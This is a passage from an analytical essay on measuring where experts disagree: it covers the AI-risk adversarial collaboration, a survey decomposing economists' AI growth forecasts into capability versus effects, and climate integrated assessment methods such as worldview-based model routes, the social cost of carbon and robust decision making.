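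Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that the concerned camp relies on long theoretical arguments because it predicts a break with history, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another replied that such arguments are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a strong sign that this one is too weak. The reply has some force, but those records come mostly from questions about the next year or two, and superforecasters have underestimated AI progress even over short periods. A third reader asked whether the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects, since otherwise they might be making an exception for AI, but nobody has tested whether they do.

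### Did the project fail?

The collaboration didn't settle the dispute, and Rosenberg and colleagues say that this raises questions about how far rational debate can change views on AI risk. But comparing it with other adversarial collaborations is a little unfair. Kahneman and Hertwig could see the results of their experiments, while the participants in the AI risk collaboration agreed on tests that mostly won't have results until 2030. Until then they had only each other's arguments, and people who already know the main arguments have little reason to change their estimates after hearing them again.

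The project did better at finding assumptions. It gave governments a good reason to pay for independent tests of dangerous abilities, since both camps consider the results relevant. It also showed that economic growth is a poor indicator of which camp is right. When asked about a year of world growth above 15% by 2070, ten participants said it would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no effect. Within the concerned camp, six thought it would lower the risk and five thought it would raise it.

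The assumptions that seem to matter most concern the longer run. From the forecasts and written reasons, Rosenberg and colleagues identified four:

- how soon AI will far exceed people in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

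A minister could ask any expert for a probability on each item in this list, but can't learn from the project how much of the gap each item explains. The organisers measured the effect of short-term questions one at a time, and the best of them accounted for about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair. They didn't ask for forecasts that assumed several cruxes had come out the same way, and they based their account of the long-run assumptions on their own reading of what participants wrote.

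Searching for tests that everyone accepts may push the most important premises aside. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in an adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness, where every theory must make a prediction, which can lead to tests of fairly peripheral claims. In the AI project, the 2030 deadline probably had a similar effect. It favoured events checkable within seven years, although the camps differed most about what would happen after that.

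The sample was also small and unusual. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff recommended or approved the concerned experts. The sceptics were mostly generalist forecasters, so the study can't separate the effect of scepticism from that of being a superforecaster, and it provides little evidence about sceptical AI scientists such as LeCun. The sceptics also received extra reading and expert sessions on the case for concern, while the concerned participants received no equivalent on the case for scepticism. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 11 people in each camp, a few top questions stayed near the top, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

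The conditional forecasts may be unreliable. Participants answered one question about two disasters caused by AI, the second larger than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned camp's median estimate was that such disasters would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. In the longer exercise, the median was 17%, below the camp's starting point, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. People may also misjudge what would persuade them. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because politicians had begun to pay attention.

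80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* praises the project as a better way to disagree than a public fight, but accepts that some of the most important questions will stay highly uncertain. That seems fair. The institute has suggested trying again with fewer people who work well together, more time and meetings in person. AI tools might also help. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes how they did so in a dispute among psychologists. The most valuable change would be to spend less time on events before 2030 and ask both camps what they would forecast if each of the four long-run assumptions were true, and if it were false.

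### A joint text without probabilities

Opponents can also write down what they agree on without making forecasts. In late 2025, two groups with opposing views did this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of extinction probabilities, had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would change society gradually, as electricity did.

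Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could match people in every area, and that if such a system arrived in the near future, it would not be normal. They also agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem, that AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure, and that governments should require more transparency from AI companies and build up their own expertise. Both thought it would be bad for a company to let AI rapidly improve itself in secret.

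A minister who must decide this year will find the joint text easier to use than a table of cruxes, because it identifies measures that both sides support for their own reasons. It is less helpful once those measures are in place. It suggests that the two sides disagree mainly about whether and when AI will match people at everything, but the 2023 camps gave almost the same probability of very powerful AI by 2100 and still differed more than a hundredfold on the probability of catastrophe. The joint text gives no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether Kokotajlo and Narayanan would agree about the danger if they agreed about the date.

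## Measuring which assumption drives the spread

Conditional forecasts can help answer the question that the joint text by Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their colleagues left open. A conditional forecast is a probability or quantity that someone predicts assuming another event has happened. An analyst asks each expert how likely AI is to become very capable by some date, and then what the expert would predict if it did and if it didn't. The answers separate disagreement about whether AI will become that capable from disagreement about what would follow if it did, which a single estimate combines.

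The fullest attempt to measure the two disputes concerns economic growth, where experts also disagree widely. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

### One gap with two possible causes

Suppose two economists, A and B, agree that the economy will grow by 2% a year if AI progress is slow and by 10% if it is rapid. A gives rapid progress a 10% chance and B gives it 90%. A's overall forecast is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%, and B's is 9.2%. They disagree only about how likely rapid progress is, so if B adopted A's probabilities, their forecasts would be identical.

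Now suppose that A and B both give rapid progress an 80% chance and both expect 2% growth if progress is slow. If progress is rapid, A expects 3% growth and B expects 11%. Their overall forecasts are again 2.8% and 9.2%, but now they disagree only about how rapid progress would affect growth.

A finance minister who sees only the overall forecasts can't tell whether the economists disagree about capability or about effects, and the two disputes require different evidence. Tests of new AI systems would gradually settle the dispute about capability but wouldn't help with the one about effects, because there both economists already expect impressive systems. To settle that one, the minister would have to watch what businesses do with the systems.

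### The survey

Karger and colleagues asked five groups both kinds of question between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who took about eight hours each. Respondents forecast growth, employment, inequality and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050, first without assuming a particular scenario and then under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

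In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform it, automated researchers do years of work in months or days, and robots can work in any home. The scenarios describe what AI systems can do cheaply and reliably, whether or not anyone uses them, so slow adoption by businesses counts as part of the effects.

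On average, the economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median forecasts of annual growth for the five years to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios, and 2.5% overall.

### Splitting the variance into four parts

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. To calculate it, Karger and colleagues needed each respondent's full range of expectations, so they fitted a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles that each respondent gave for growth overall, and another to those for growth in the rapid scenario. They had no percentiles for the slow and moderate scenarios, so they combined the two and inferred each person's expectations from their other answers. For example, someone who expects 2.5% growth overall and 3.3% after rapid progress, and who gives rapid progress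 a 14% chance, must expect about 2.4% after slow or moderate progress.

Now imagine picking a forecaster at random, then a scenario using that forecaster's probabilities, then a growth rate from the forecaster's curve for that scenario. The variance of the results is the total to be explained. By the law of total variance, the variance of any quantity equals the average variance inside groups plus the variance of the groups' averages. The researchers applied this law three times. Let Y be growth, I the forecaster, R the scenario, and m(R) the average forecast for that scenario across everyone. With E for an average, V for a variance and a vertical bar for "given", the result is

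V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[V(m(R) | I)] + V(E[m(R) | I])

The table lists the four terms in the same order, with their shares of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
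| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

Disagreement makes up 16.4% of the variance, and 16.1 of those 16.4 percentage points concern growth within a scenario, so about 98% of the measured disagreement is about effects. The same calculation gives 96% or 97% for the AI experts, the superforecasters and the public.

The last two rows of the table add up to the 5.2% of variance between scenarios, and nearly all of that share is individual economists' own doubt about which scenario will happen. A thread announcing the study, which Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes, wrongly attributed the whole 5.2% to "disagreement about AI capabilities themselves". Doubt also outweighs disagreement in the other rows and makes up about five sixths of the total variance, whereas Murphy and colleagues found the two about equal in their panel.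 The difference may come from the subject, since growth has a long and fairly steady record on which most forecasters base their answers.

With two scenarios, the last term equals the variance of the forecasters' probabilities for rapid progress, multiplied by the squared gap between the average growth forecasts for the two scenarios. When A and B disagree only about capability, this is 0.16 × 8² = 10.24, the variance of 2.8 and 9.2. The economists' published figures imply that their probabilities for rapid progress had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and that they expected rapid progress to add only about 1 point to growth. If they had expected it to add 8 points, as A and B do, the same differences in probability would have accounted for more than half of the disagreement. The 0.3% is so low largely because the economists thought that growth would depend little on how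 capable AI becomes.

A check that needs no fitted curves gives the same result. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had a median growth forecast of 2.6% for 2030, compared with 2.2% for the rest. When both groups assumed rapid progress, their medians were 3.3% and 3.5%. Dividing the economists by their views on its effects produces a much larger difference. About a quarter expected growth of at least 5% after rapid progress. Their median forecast for that scenario was that 46.6% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 58% for the other economists.

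In their written reasons, the economists most often explained modest growth by slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Some also mentioned shortages of energy and chips. A government can monitor these assumptions. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 8% of American working hours in 2030 if AI progress was slow and 24.2% if it was rapid, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024.

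### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 published forecasts and sets out the main assumptions behind 12 of them. Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in a passage that Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

Some of the 14 forecasts support this. The economist Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI can help with 20% of tasks and that companies will profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. That is 4.6% of all tasks, and he estimates that it would raise productivity by at most 0.71% over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model a scenario in which AI can do every task within 20 years, and growth reaches about 18% a year. People who shared one economic theory could produce both results by making different assumptions about what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues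 accept that this partly reconciles the sceptics with the optimists.

Other forecasts on the list fit Cunningham's conclusion less well. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Part of that difference concerns how many tasks companies will find it worthwhile to automate, which is an economic question. Published models also don't always reflect what people believe. The 30% forecast comes from a model whose lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years.

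*Taking AGI Literally*, a later draft by Cunningham (2026), supposes that computers could do everything people do and concludes that "things would go bananas". The median economist in the survey expected that if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, annual growth around 2050 would be 3.5%, less than America averaged between 1951 and 1973. Perhaps the gap between "most tasks" and "everything" explains the difference. If it doesn't, Cunningham and the median economist disagree about economics after all.

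### Reasons to doubt the 98%

The result depends on how the researchers separated disagreement about capability from disagreement about effects. Whether AI in 2030 will be an assistant or a capable collaborator is a question about capability, but because the researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios, their calculation counts any resulting difference in growth forecasts as a disagreement about effects. The economists disagreed more about the slow scenario, where the middle half of their probabilities ran from 16.8% to 60%, than about the rapid one, where it ran from 6.7% to 20%. The error is probably modest, because the median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that separating the two scenarios would lower the share attributed to effects from 98% to a little under 90%.

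Each scenario is also broad. Of two people who assume rapid progress, one may picture systems that barely pass the threshold and the other systems far beyond it, and their differences would again count as effects. Karger and colleagues concede that this would weaken the contrast with Cunningham. They think the problem was limited, because respondents who departed from the written scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

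The forecasts for 2050 are more exposed to this problem, because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two people can agree about AI in 2030 but expect very different systems in 2045, and the calculation would count that difference as disagreement about economics. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 39.7% of the variance in economists' forecasts and 61.7% of the variance in AI experts' forecasts.

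The questionnaire may have made the answers on capability more similar. Respondents estimated how likely a panel of experts was to choose each scenario, so they had to predict the panel's verdict as well as the technology. They also saw what an earlier group of experts had forecast about such a vote, which gave everyone the same starting point.

The researchers dropped answers that implied a negative variance. For example, an economist might give rapid progress a 40% chance and have a standard deviation for growth of 2 points in that scenario but only 1 point overall. The rapid scenario would then contribute 0.4 × 4, or 1.6, to the variance, but the total variance is only 1, so the other scenarios would have to contribute a negative amount. Such cases made up 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, according to the paper's main text, but 6% to 16% according to a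 table in the appendix. High probabilities for rapid progress make this contradiction more likely, so dropping these answers probably removed some of the disagreement about capability.

The low probability of the rapid scenario has the opposite effect. The economists' central growth forecasts had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points assuming rapid progress and 0.5 points otherwise. Rapid progress gets a weight of only 14%, so the total spread mostly reflects the smaller disagreement. If economists came to think rapid progress was likely, they would disagree more about growth overall, and most of the added disagreement would be about the effects of AI progress. That shift may have begun, since the median economist on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave the rapid scenario 20% in February 2026, twice the median in this survey.

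The most serious doubt is about who took part. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts and kept 121, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The researchers also counted growth above 10% a year as 10% to limit the influence of outliers, although a quarter of the AI experts expected at least that much around 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The survey has few people who consider explosive growth both possible and likely, and including more of them would raise the share of disagreement that is about capability. The finding looks solid for economists who expect moderate growth in every scenario, but it can't establish why they disagree with people who forecast 18% or 30%.

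### Would the method work for catastrophe?

Nobody seems to have published such a split for forecasts of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute has much of the necessary data, because its panel gave probabilities of an AI-caused catastrophe after both slow and rapid progress. It has already used the individual answers to calculate AI's share of each panelist's estimate of total catastrophic risk. The median share was about 30% after slow progress and 67% after rapid progress. But it doesn't seem to have calculated how much of the panelists' disagreement about the danger comes from their different expectations about AI progress.

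The published medians allow a rough guess. Someone who accepted the panel's medians would put the risk by 2100 at 2% if certain of slow progress and at 10% if certain of rapid progress. Even total disagreement about AI in 2030 would produce only a fivefold gap, while the camps in the 2023 collaboration ended up more than 160 times apart. Most of that gap must come from beliefs about AI's effects or about AI after 2030. The camps made nearly identical forecasts of AI's abilities in 2100, which suggests that beliefs about its effects and about the timing of progress between 2030 and 2100 matter more.

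There may be no exact answer, because the effects of the two disputes can multiply. Suppose a sceptic gives rapid AI progress a 10% chance and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if it happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. A concerned expert gives rapid progress a 60% chance and puts those risks at 30% and 5%. Their overall estimates are 0.19% and 20%. If they agreed on the chance of rapid progress, the amount by which the gap narrowed would depend on whose estimate they both adopted.

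| Chance of rapid progress | Sceptic's risk | Concerned expert's risk | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps their own | 0.19% | 20% | 19.8 |
| Both use the sceptic's 10% | 0.19% | 7.5% | 7.3 |
| Both use the concerned expert's 60% | 0.64% | 20% | 19.4 |

Capability explains 63% of the gap if we use the sceptic's view of AI progress, but 2% if we use the concerned expert's. The four-part formula avoids choosing between them by using averages across the whole group, which gives a single answer but hides how much that answer depends on who is in the group. When there are two camps, an adviser should present both calculations to the minister. Here they show that evidence of slow progress would bring the two experts much closer together, while evidence of rapid progress would leave them almost as far apart.

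Variance also gives little weight to differences between very low estimates, so an analyst could repeat the split using log odds and report whether the same assumption still accounts for the largest share of the spread.

### AI systems as conditional forecasters

Collecting conditional forecasts from people is expensive. The survey paid its experts $100 an hour, and each new scenario adds questions for every outcome. AI forecasters could answer hundreds of these questions for very little money, and companies such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen already offer this. In November 2026 it was still unclear whether the answers were good enough. Alexander, who had spoken to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the institute tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, seemingly because they didn't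 fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected them to improve gradually. They hoped to have results from a better test within a few months.

High scores on existing tests don't resolve the matter. AI has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but that test includes only yes-or-no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out. The economists' survey required a range of growth rates for each scenario.

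A good conditional forecast can also mislead readers who take it as a causal claim. In Alexander's example, voters might elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad. A forecast of a bad economy after a Democratic win would then not show whether the party's policies do harm. Similarly, rapid AI progress may be more likely in a world with cheap energy and no major war, where growth would be higher anyway. This hardly matters for finding out where experts disagree, but a minister considering whether to slow AI down needs to know what the slowdown itself would change.

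AI systems might get closer to causal answers by forecasting many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to forecast. The institute is testing this approach in Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the result.

Even an accurate AI forecaster couldn't replace the experts in this exercise, because finding where they disagree requires their own probabilities. Kauk's language models gave a much narrower range of estimates than human researchers did, so a panel of AI systems would probably understate the split. AI could be more useful for choosing the questions. It could test several hundred conditions and pass on the few that change its own forecast most, so that the experts could spend their eight hours on those. There is no evidence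 yet that these conditions would be the ones that divide the experts.

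## Running rival worldviews through the same model in climate assessment

To answer a conditional question, a forecaster has to work out in their head what would follow from the condition. Climate researchers can use a computer model for that step. They run it with one camp's assumptions and then with the other's, so any difference in the results must come from the assumptions. In the 1990s a Dutch team also simulated governments that followed one camp's advice in a world that worked as another camp expected.

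### What the models do

An integrated assessment model combines natural, economic and social processes so that researchers can compare policies. In DICE, a well-known example by the economist William Nordhaus, economic activity causes emissions, emissions warm the climate, and warming reduces later output. Cutting emissions also reduces output. The computer searches for the path of investment and emission cuts that gives people the most welfare over time. Janssen and de Vries, in *Global Modelling*, describe DICE as having a single decision maker who rules the whole world with perfect knowledge.

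Modellers make value judgements when they define welfare. To add up gains and losses from different years, they choose a discount rate, the percentage by which a gain or loss counts for less with each year of delay. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as $13.80 today at a rate of 2%, but as $0.76 at 5%. Modellers also decide whether a poor person's lost dollar counts for more than a rich person's. Tavoni and Valente (2022), in *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modeling of Climate Change*, argue that these judgements are the most uncertain and least understood part of climate models.

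Many of the factual assumptions are also open to dispute. In the standard run of World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, industry and population grow and then collapse as resources run out. Critics at the University of Sussex found equally plausible assumptions under which industrial output could grow without limit. Janssen and de Vries sum up the complaint as "Malthus in, Malthus out", after the economist who expected population to grow faster than the food supply.

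### Three worldviews as settings

Marjolein van Asselt and Jan Rotmans, researchers at RIVM, the Dutch institute for public health and the environment, wanted to make such choices explicit. They distinguish two sources of uncertainty. One is variability in the world, including chance, conflicting values, erratic human behaviour and technological surprises. The other is limited knowledge, which ranges from measurement error and missing data to contradictory evidence and things nobody can know.

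Modellers usually deal with uncertainty by giving each doubtful number a range and running the model thousands of times with random draws. This works for measurement error, but it can't represent a conflict of values or show a minister who would expect which result. RIVM's *Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Modelling*, by van Asselt, Rotmans and two colleagues, proposed an alternative called a model route. *The TARGETS Model* (Rotmans, van Asselt and colleagues, 1997) defines this as "a chain of biased interpretations of the crucial uncertainties in a model". All the contested numbers in a run are chosen from one perspective, so the biases are at least consistent with each other.

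The perspectives came from cultural theory, an account of social attitudes by Michael Thompson and colleagues. Hierarchists believe nature tolerates strain up to a limit, and they want experts and governments to keep society within it. Egalitarians believe nature is fragile, and they want to prevent harm, consume less and share more equally. Individualists believe nature is robust and human ingenuity will keep finding resources, so they want governments to leave markets free to adapt. The theory also describes fatalists, but in *Uncertainties in perspective*, Rotmans and de Vries (1997) built policies only for the three perspectives they considered active.

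Each perspective combines a worldview (beliefs about how the world works) with a management style (the policies its holders prefer). The table gives examples from the energy part of TARGETS, RIVM's model of the world from 1900 to 2100, described in *Energy Systems in Transition* (de Vries, Beusen and Janssen, 1997).

| | Hierarchist | Egalitarian | Individualist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in energy efficiency, apart from price effects | 1% | 1.5% | faster than 1% |
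| Efficiency of fuel-burning power stations in 2100 | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Natural gas | medium supply | scarcer and dearer | half the hierarchist cost |
| Carbon tax | none | $500 per tonne of carbon from 2020 | none |
| Carbon emissions in 2100, in billions of tonnes a year | more than 20 | 3–4 | 10–12 |

The last row also reflects different assumptions about population and economic growth, which are lowest in the egalitarian run.

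De Vries and colleagues also tried random draws, keeping each perspective's population and growth but drawing the other contested numbers from anywhere between the three perspectives' values. With hierarchist growth, 95% of the runs gave emissions of 11.5 to 17 billion tonnes in 2100, and the hierarchists' own forecast fell outside that range. De Vries and colleagues concluded that the forecast was implausible. But the result may only show that hierarchists disagree with the other two camps on several questions at once, since most random draws include some of the others' optimism about technology. Bates's random combinations of survey answers mixed people's views in the same way.

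### When the policy doesn't suit the world

Three management styles and three worldviews give nine combinations. De Vries, Rotmans and colleagues (1997), in *Global Change*, call the three matching pairs utopias and the six mismatches dystopias. The table describes five of the nine, mostly using figures from a column by Donella Meadows (1997), who had worked on World3.

| Policy | How the world works | Result by 2100 |
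|---|---|---|
| Hierarchist | Hierarchist | 12 billion people, life expectancy of 81, warming of about 2.2°C |
| Individualist | Individualist | More than 13 billion people, with twice the average income of the hierarchist utopia and a mild climate |
| Egalitarian | Egalitarian | 7.5 billion people with modest incomes; the lowest emissions of the three utopias but the most disrupted climate |
| Individualist | Egalitarian | Food production plummets, life expectancy falls to 60, and the sea rises about 1.5 metres |
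| Egalitarian | Individualist | Hardly any climate change, but people are poorer than they needed to be |

The worst outcomes came from medium or high growth in a fragile world under hierarchist or individualist policies. De Vries and colleagues concluded that governments with an individualist style should heed environmentalists' warnings. Meadows also thought it was obviously better to be too careful than too greedy, adding "but then I'm a green." People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about which mistake is worse.

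The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers matched economic growth to the management style in all nine combinations. An egalitarian government had low growth however robust the world was, so the lost wealth is largely an assumption. Rotmans and colleagues explain that they set growth from outside the model because they didn't want controversies in economics to dominate the results and lacked the expertise to model growth well. A similar shortcut would be a serious flaw in a model of AI policy, where experts also disagree about how much would be lost through caution.

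The energy runs are more useful for identifying the assumptions behind a policy. They included a third choice, the growth of population and the economy, which makes 27 combinations, or 24 without the utopias. With individualist growth and disappointing technology, emissions rose far above 20 billion tonnes by 2100, and the carbon tax cut them by 40–55%. With egalitarian growth, emissions stayed below 8 billion tonnes under all three views of technology, and the tax could be an expensive mistake. A minister could conclude that the case for a high carbon tax depends heavily on expected growth.

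The simulations also suggest that evidence about who is right may arrive slowly. In 2020 the hierarchist and individualist utopias differed by less than 15% on all but six of 21 indicators, but they were far apart by 2100. In a simpler climate model, Janssen and de Vries let simulated decision makers change their worldview when observations surprised them. Average emissions were similar until about the middle of this century, whichever worldview was true. If the climate was sensitive, the decision makers then cut emissions sharply, but the world still warmed by about 2.5°C. The AI forecasters who largely agreed on shorter-run indicators in 2022 may likewise get most of the informative evidence after the important decisions have been made.

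### Who chooses the worldviews and the equations?

RIVM's method was more ambitious than its first results. By 1995 RIVM had run model routes only for fertility, and its climate routes were still described only in words because the model was late. By 1997 TARGETS combined submodels for population and health, energy, water, land and food, and chemical cycles, including the climate. The team had compared the submodels with data from 1900 to 1990, but it had not systematically checked whether the equations correctly described the real system. In the energy runs, governments stuck with failing policies for a century, which de Vries and colleagues admit no real government would do.

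The three perspectives are also somewhat arbitrary. Real people mix them, and de Vries and colleagues call their descriptions caricatures. They mention energy companies that praise the market while calling for environmentally friendly technology, and governments that adopt egalitarian concerns about nuclear safety. Putting a caricature into a model can still expose tensions within a view. Egalitarians expected clean energy to improve quickly and cheap oil and gas to run out soon, yet they feared the very high emissions in official forecasts, which would be hard to reach if both expectations were right.

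Using one perspective as the reference case can also create bias. Rotmans and de Vries (1997), in *Towards integrated assessment of global change*, used the hierarchist utopia as their reference case because it resembled many reputable scenario studies. This makes the other two perspectives look like departures from the norm, even though nobody has shown that the reference case is more likely.

Changing a model's settings doesn't help people who disagree about its equations. De Vries and colleagues concede that their energy model is biased because it gives relative prices a large role in fuel choice. Such disputes can be hard to settle. When Janssen replaced the three climate equations in DICE with a more detailed climate model, similar emissions led to quite different concentrations of carbon dioxide. Economists replied that the extra detail made no significant difference to their conclusions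 about costs and benefits, and they preferred a simple model whose best solution they could verify. Natural scientists welcomed the better climate model but wanted to simulate the effects of particular human activities, not search for an optimum. Janssen and de Vries concluded that researchers should use several models with different structures.

More models and worldviews mean more results to read. Reporting 21 indicators for nine combinations already takes 189 numbers for a single year. De Vries and colleagues discussed only a few of their 24 mismatched energy runs, choosing those with plausible and consistent stories, so readers again depended on the modellers' judgement.

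The main drawback is that each perspective changes many settings at once, which makes it hard for a minister to tell which assumption matters. The fourth row of the dystopia table shows that individualist policies can fail badly in a fragile world, but not whether the failure comes from a sensitive climate, scarce resources or poor technology. Researchers could find out by starting from the individualist utopia and changing one belief at a time until the policy fails.

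### Opening up the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the total harm, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to judge whether rules on cars or power stations are worth their cost. From 2010 the US government calculated it with three models: DICE, PAGE and FUND. Officials ran each model 10,000 times for each of five scenarios and gave the three models equal weight. At a 3% discount rate, the average harm from a tonne in 2010 was about $28 in DICE, $30 in PAGE and $6 in FUND, and the pooled figure was $21. Readers couldn't tell from the $21 that the models differed fivefold, or why. The government published separate figures for discount rates of 2.5%, 3% and 5%, so readers could see how much that choice mattered.

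In 2017 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended that the government build one framework, with separate modules for population and the economy, climate, damages and discounting, instead of averaging the results of whole models. Specialists could then examine each module and its uncertainty. The Environmental Protection Agency largely followed this advice in 2023, though it still averaged three versions of the damage module with equal weight.

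Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, traced the disagreement to its sources. They collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies and recorded the assumptions behind each. The mean for emissions around 2020 was $132 a tonne, but the median was $39, because a minority of estimates were extremely high. They measured how the logarithm of the estimates varied with each assumption, after removing differences between the studies' average results.

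| Source of variation | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 25% |
| Choice of model and uncertainty about models | 24% |
| Whether climate damage slows later economic growth | 13% |
| How the model represents the Earth system | 7% |
| Size of damages and ability to adapt | 6% |
| Extra weight for losses to poorer people | 3% |

An assumption can have a large effect and still account for a small share of the variance. Giving extra weight to poorer people's losses more than doubled the estimates on average, the largest effect of any structural change the researchers examined. Its share of the variance is probably low because few studies apply that weighting. A minister who cares about global poverty would need to know about the doubling, but an adviser who ranked assumptions by variance alone might never mention it.

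Moore and colleagues also surveyed the studies' authors, who thought that published estimates were too low overall because too few studies used the newer model structures, many damages were missing, and discount rates were too high. Moore and colleagues then trained a machine-learning model on the literature and used it to reweight the estimates towards the structures and discount rates that these experts favoured. This raised the mean to $283, with a 90% range from $32 to $874. The working-paper version gives a median of $185. The $283 is also a pooled number, but a reader can trace the increase to particular choices.

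Experts can also agree on a climate policy without agreeing on its premises. Frikk Nesje and colleagues compared philosophers' and economists' recommendations on discounting, and stated their result in the title of their 2023 paper, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. A standard formula shows how this can happen:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate at which we care less about people simply because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. Suppose growth is 2%. Someone who chooses 1% for δ and 0.5 for η gets a discount rate of 2%, and so does someone who chooses zero for δ and 1 for η. Both value $100 of damage a century from now at about $14. If expected growth drops to 0.5%, the first person's rate becomes 1.25% and the second's 0.5%,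 so the first values the same damage at about $29 and the second at about $61. Because their agreement depended on the growth forecast, an adviser should record δ and η separately even when the discount rates match.

### Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, starts from a proposed policy instead of a worldview. Analysts run the policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without having to agree on how likely each one is. They mark the runs where the policy performs badly and use a search algorithm to look for the few conditions that most of those runs share. They then change the policy to perform better under these conditions and test it again.

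A water agency in southern California tested its long-term plan this way. The plan became too expensive mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. Managers could watch for those three conditions without deciding which climate forecast was right.

Analysts often measure failure by regret, which is a policy's loss minus the loss from the best available policy in the same circumstances. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and take the two AI camps' final estimates of its probability, 0.12% and 20%. The government can restrict AI now, which costs 20 units and halves the risk, or it can spend 2 units on monitoring and impose the restriction only after a warning. Assume for now that a warning comes if and only if the concerned camp is right, and that acting late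 removes 45% of the risk instead of half.

| Policy | Expected loss if the sceptics are right | Expected loss if the concerned camp is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.2 | 200 | 80 |
| Restrict now | 20.6 | 120 | 19.4 |
| Monitor, then restrict after a warning | 3.2 | 132 | 12 |

With only the first two policies, picking the smaller regret always gives the same answer as averaging the camps with equal weight, so it doesn't avoid averaging. The search becomes more useful when it leads someone to design a third policy. Monitoring has the smallest regret in the table, but only because of the assumption that a warning always comes in time. If the concerned camp is right and the chance of a timely warning is below about 89%, restricting now has the smaller regret. A minister who favours monitoring should therefore ask both camps how likely a timely warning is. Irving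 is pessimistic on this point.

The method still relies on analysts to choose the equations, the range of each assumption and the threshold for failure. A very wide range can make almost any policy fail in some scenario. The minister then has to judge whether those failures are likely enough to matter, and so has to return to the disputed probabilities.

### What could carry over to AI

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) applies integrated assessment to AI. In the model, investment pays for chips and research, which increase "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of work tasks and do each one more efficiently. This raises output, and part of it pays for further investment in AI. In an interactive version, anyone can change the assumptions about how much computing full automation requires, how far human work remains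 a bottleneck, how quickly the economy can build new capital and how much research improves the technology.

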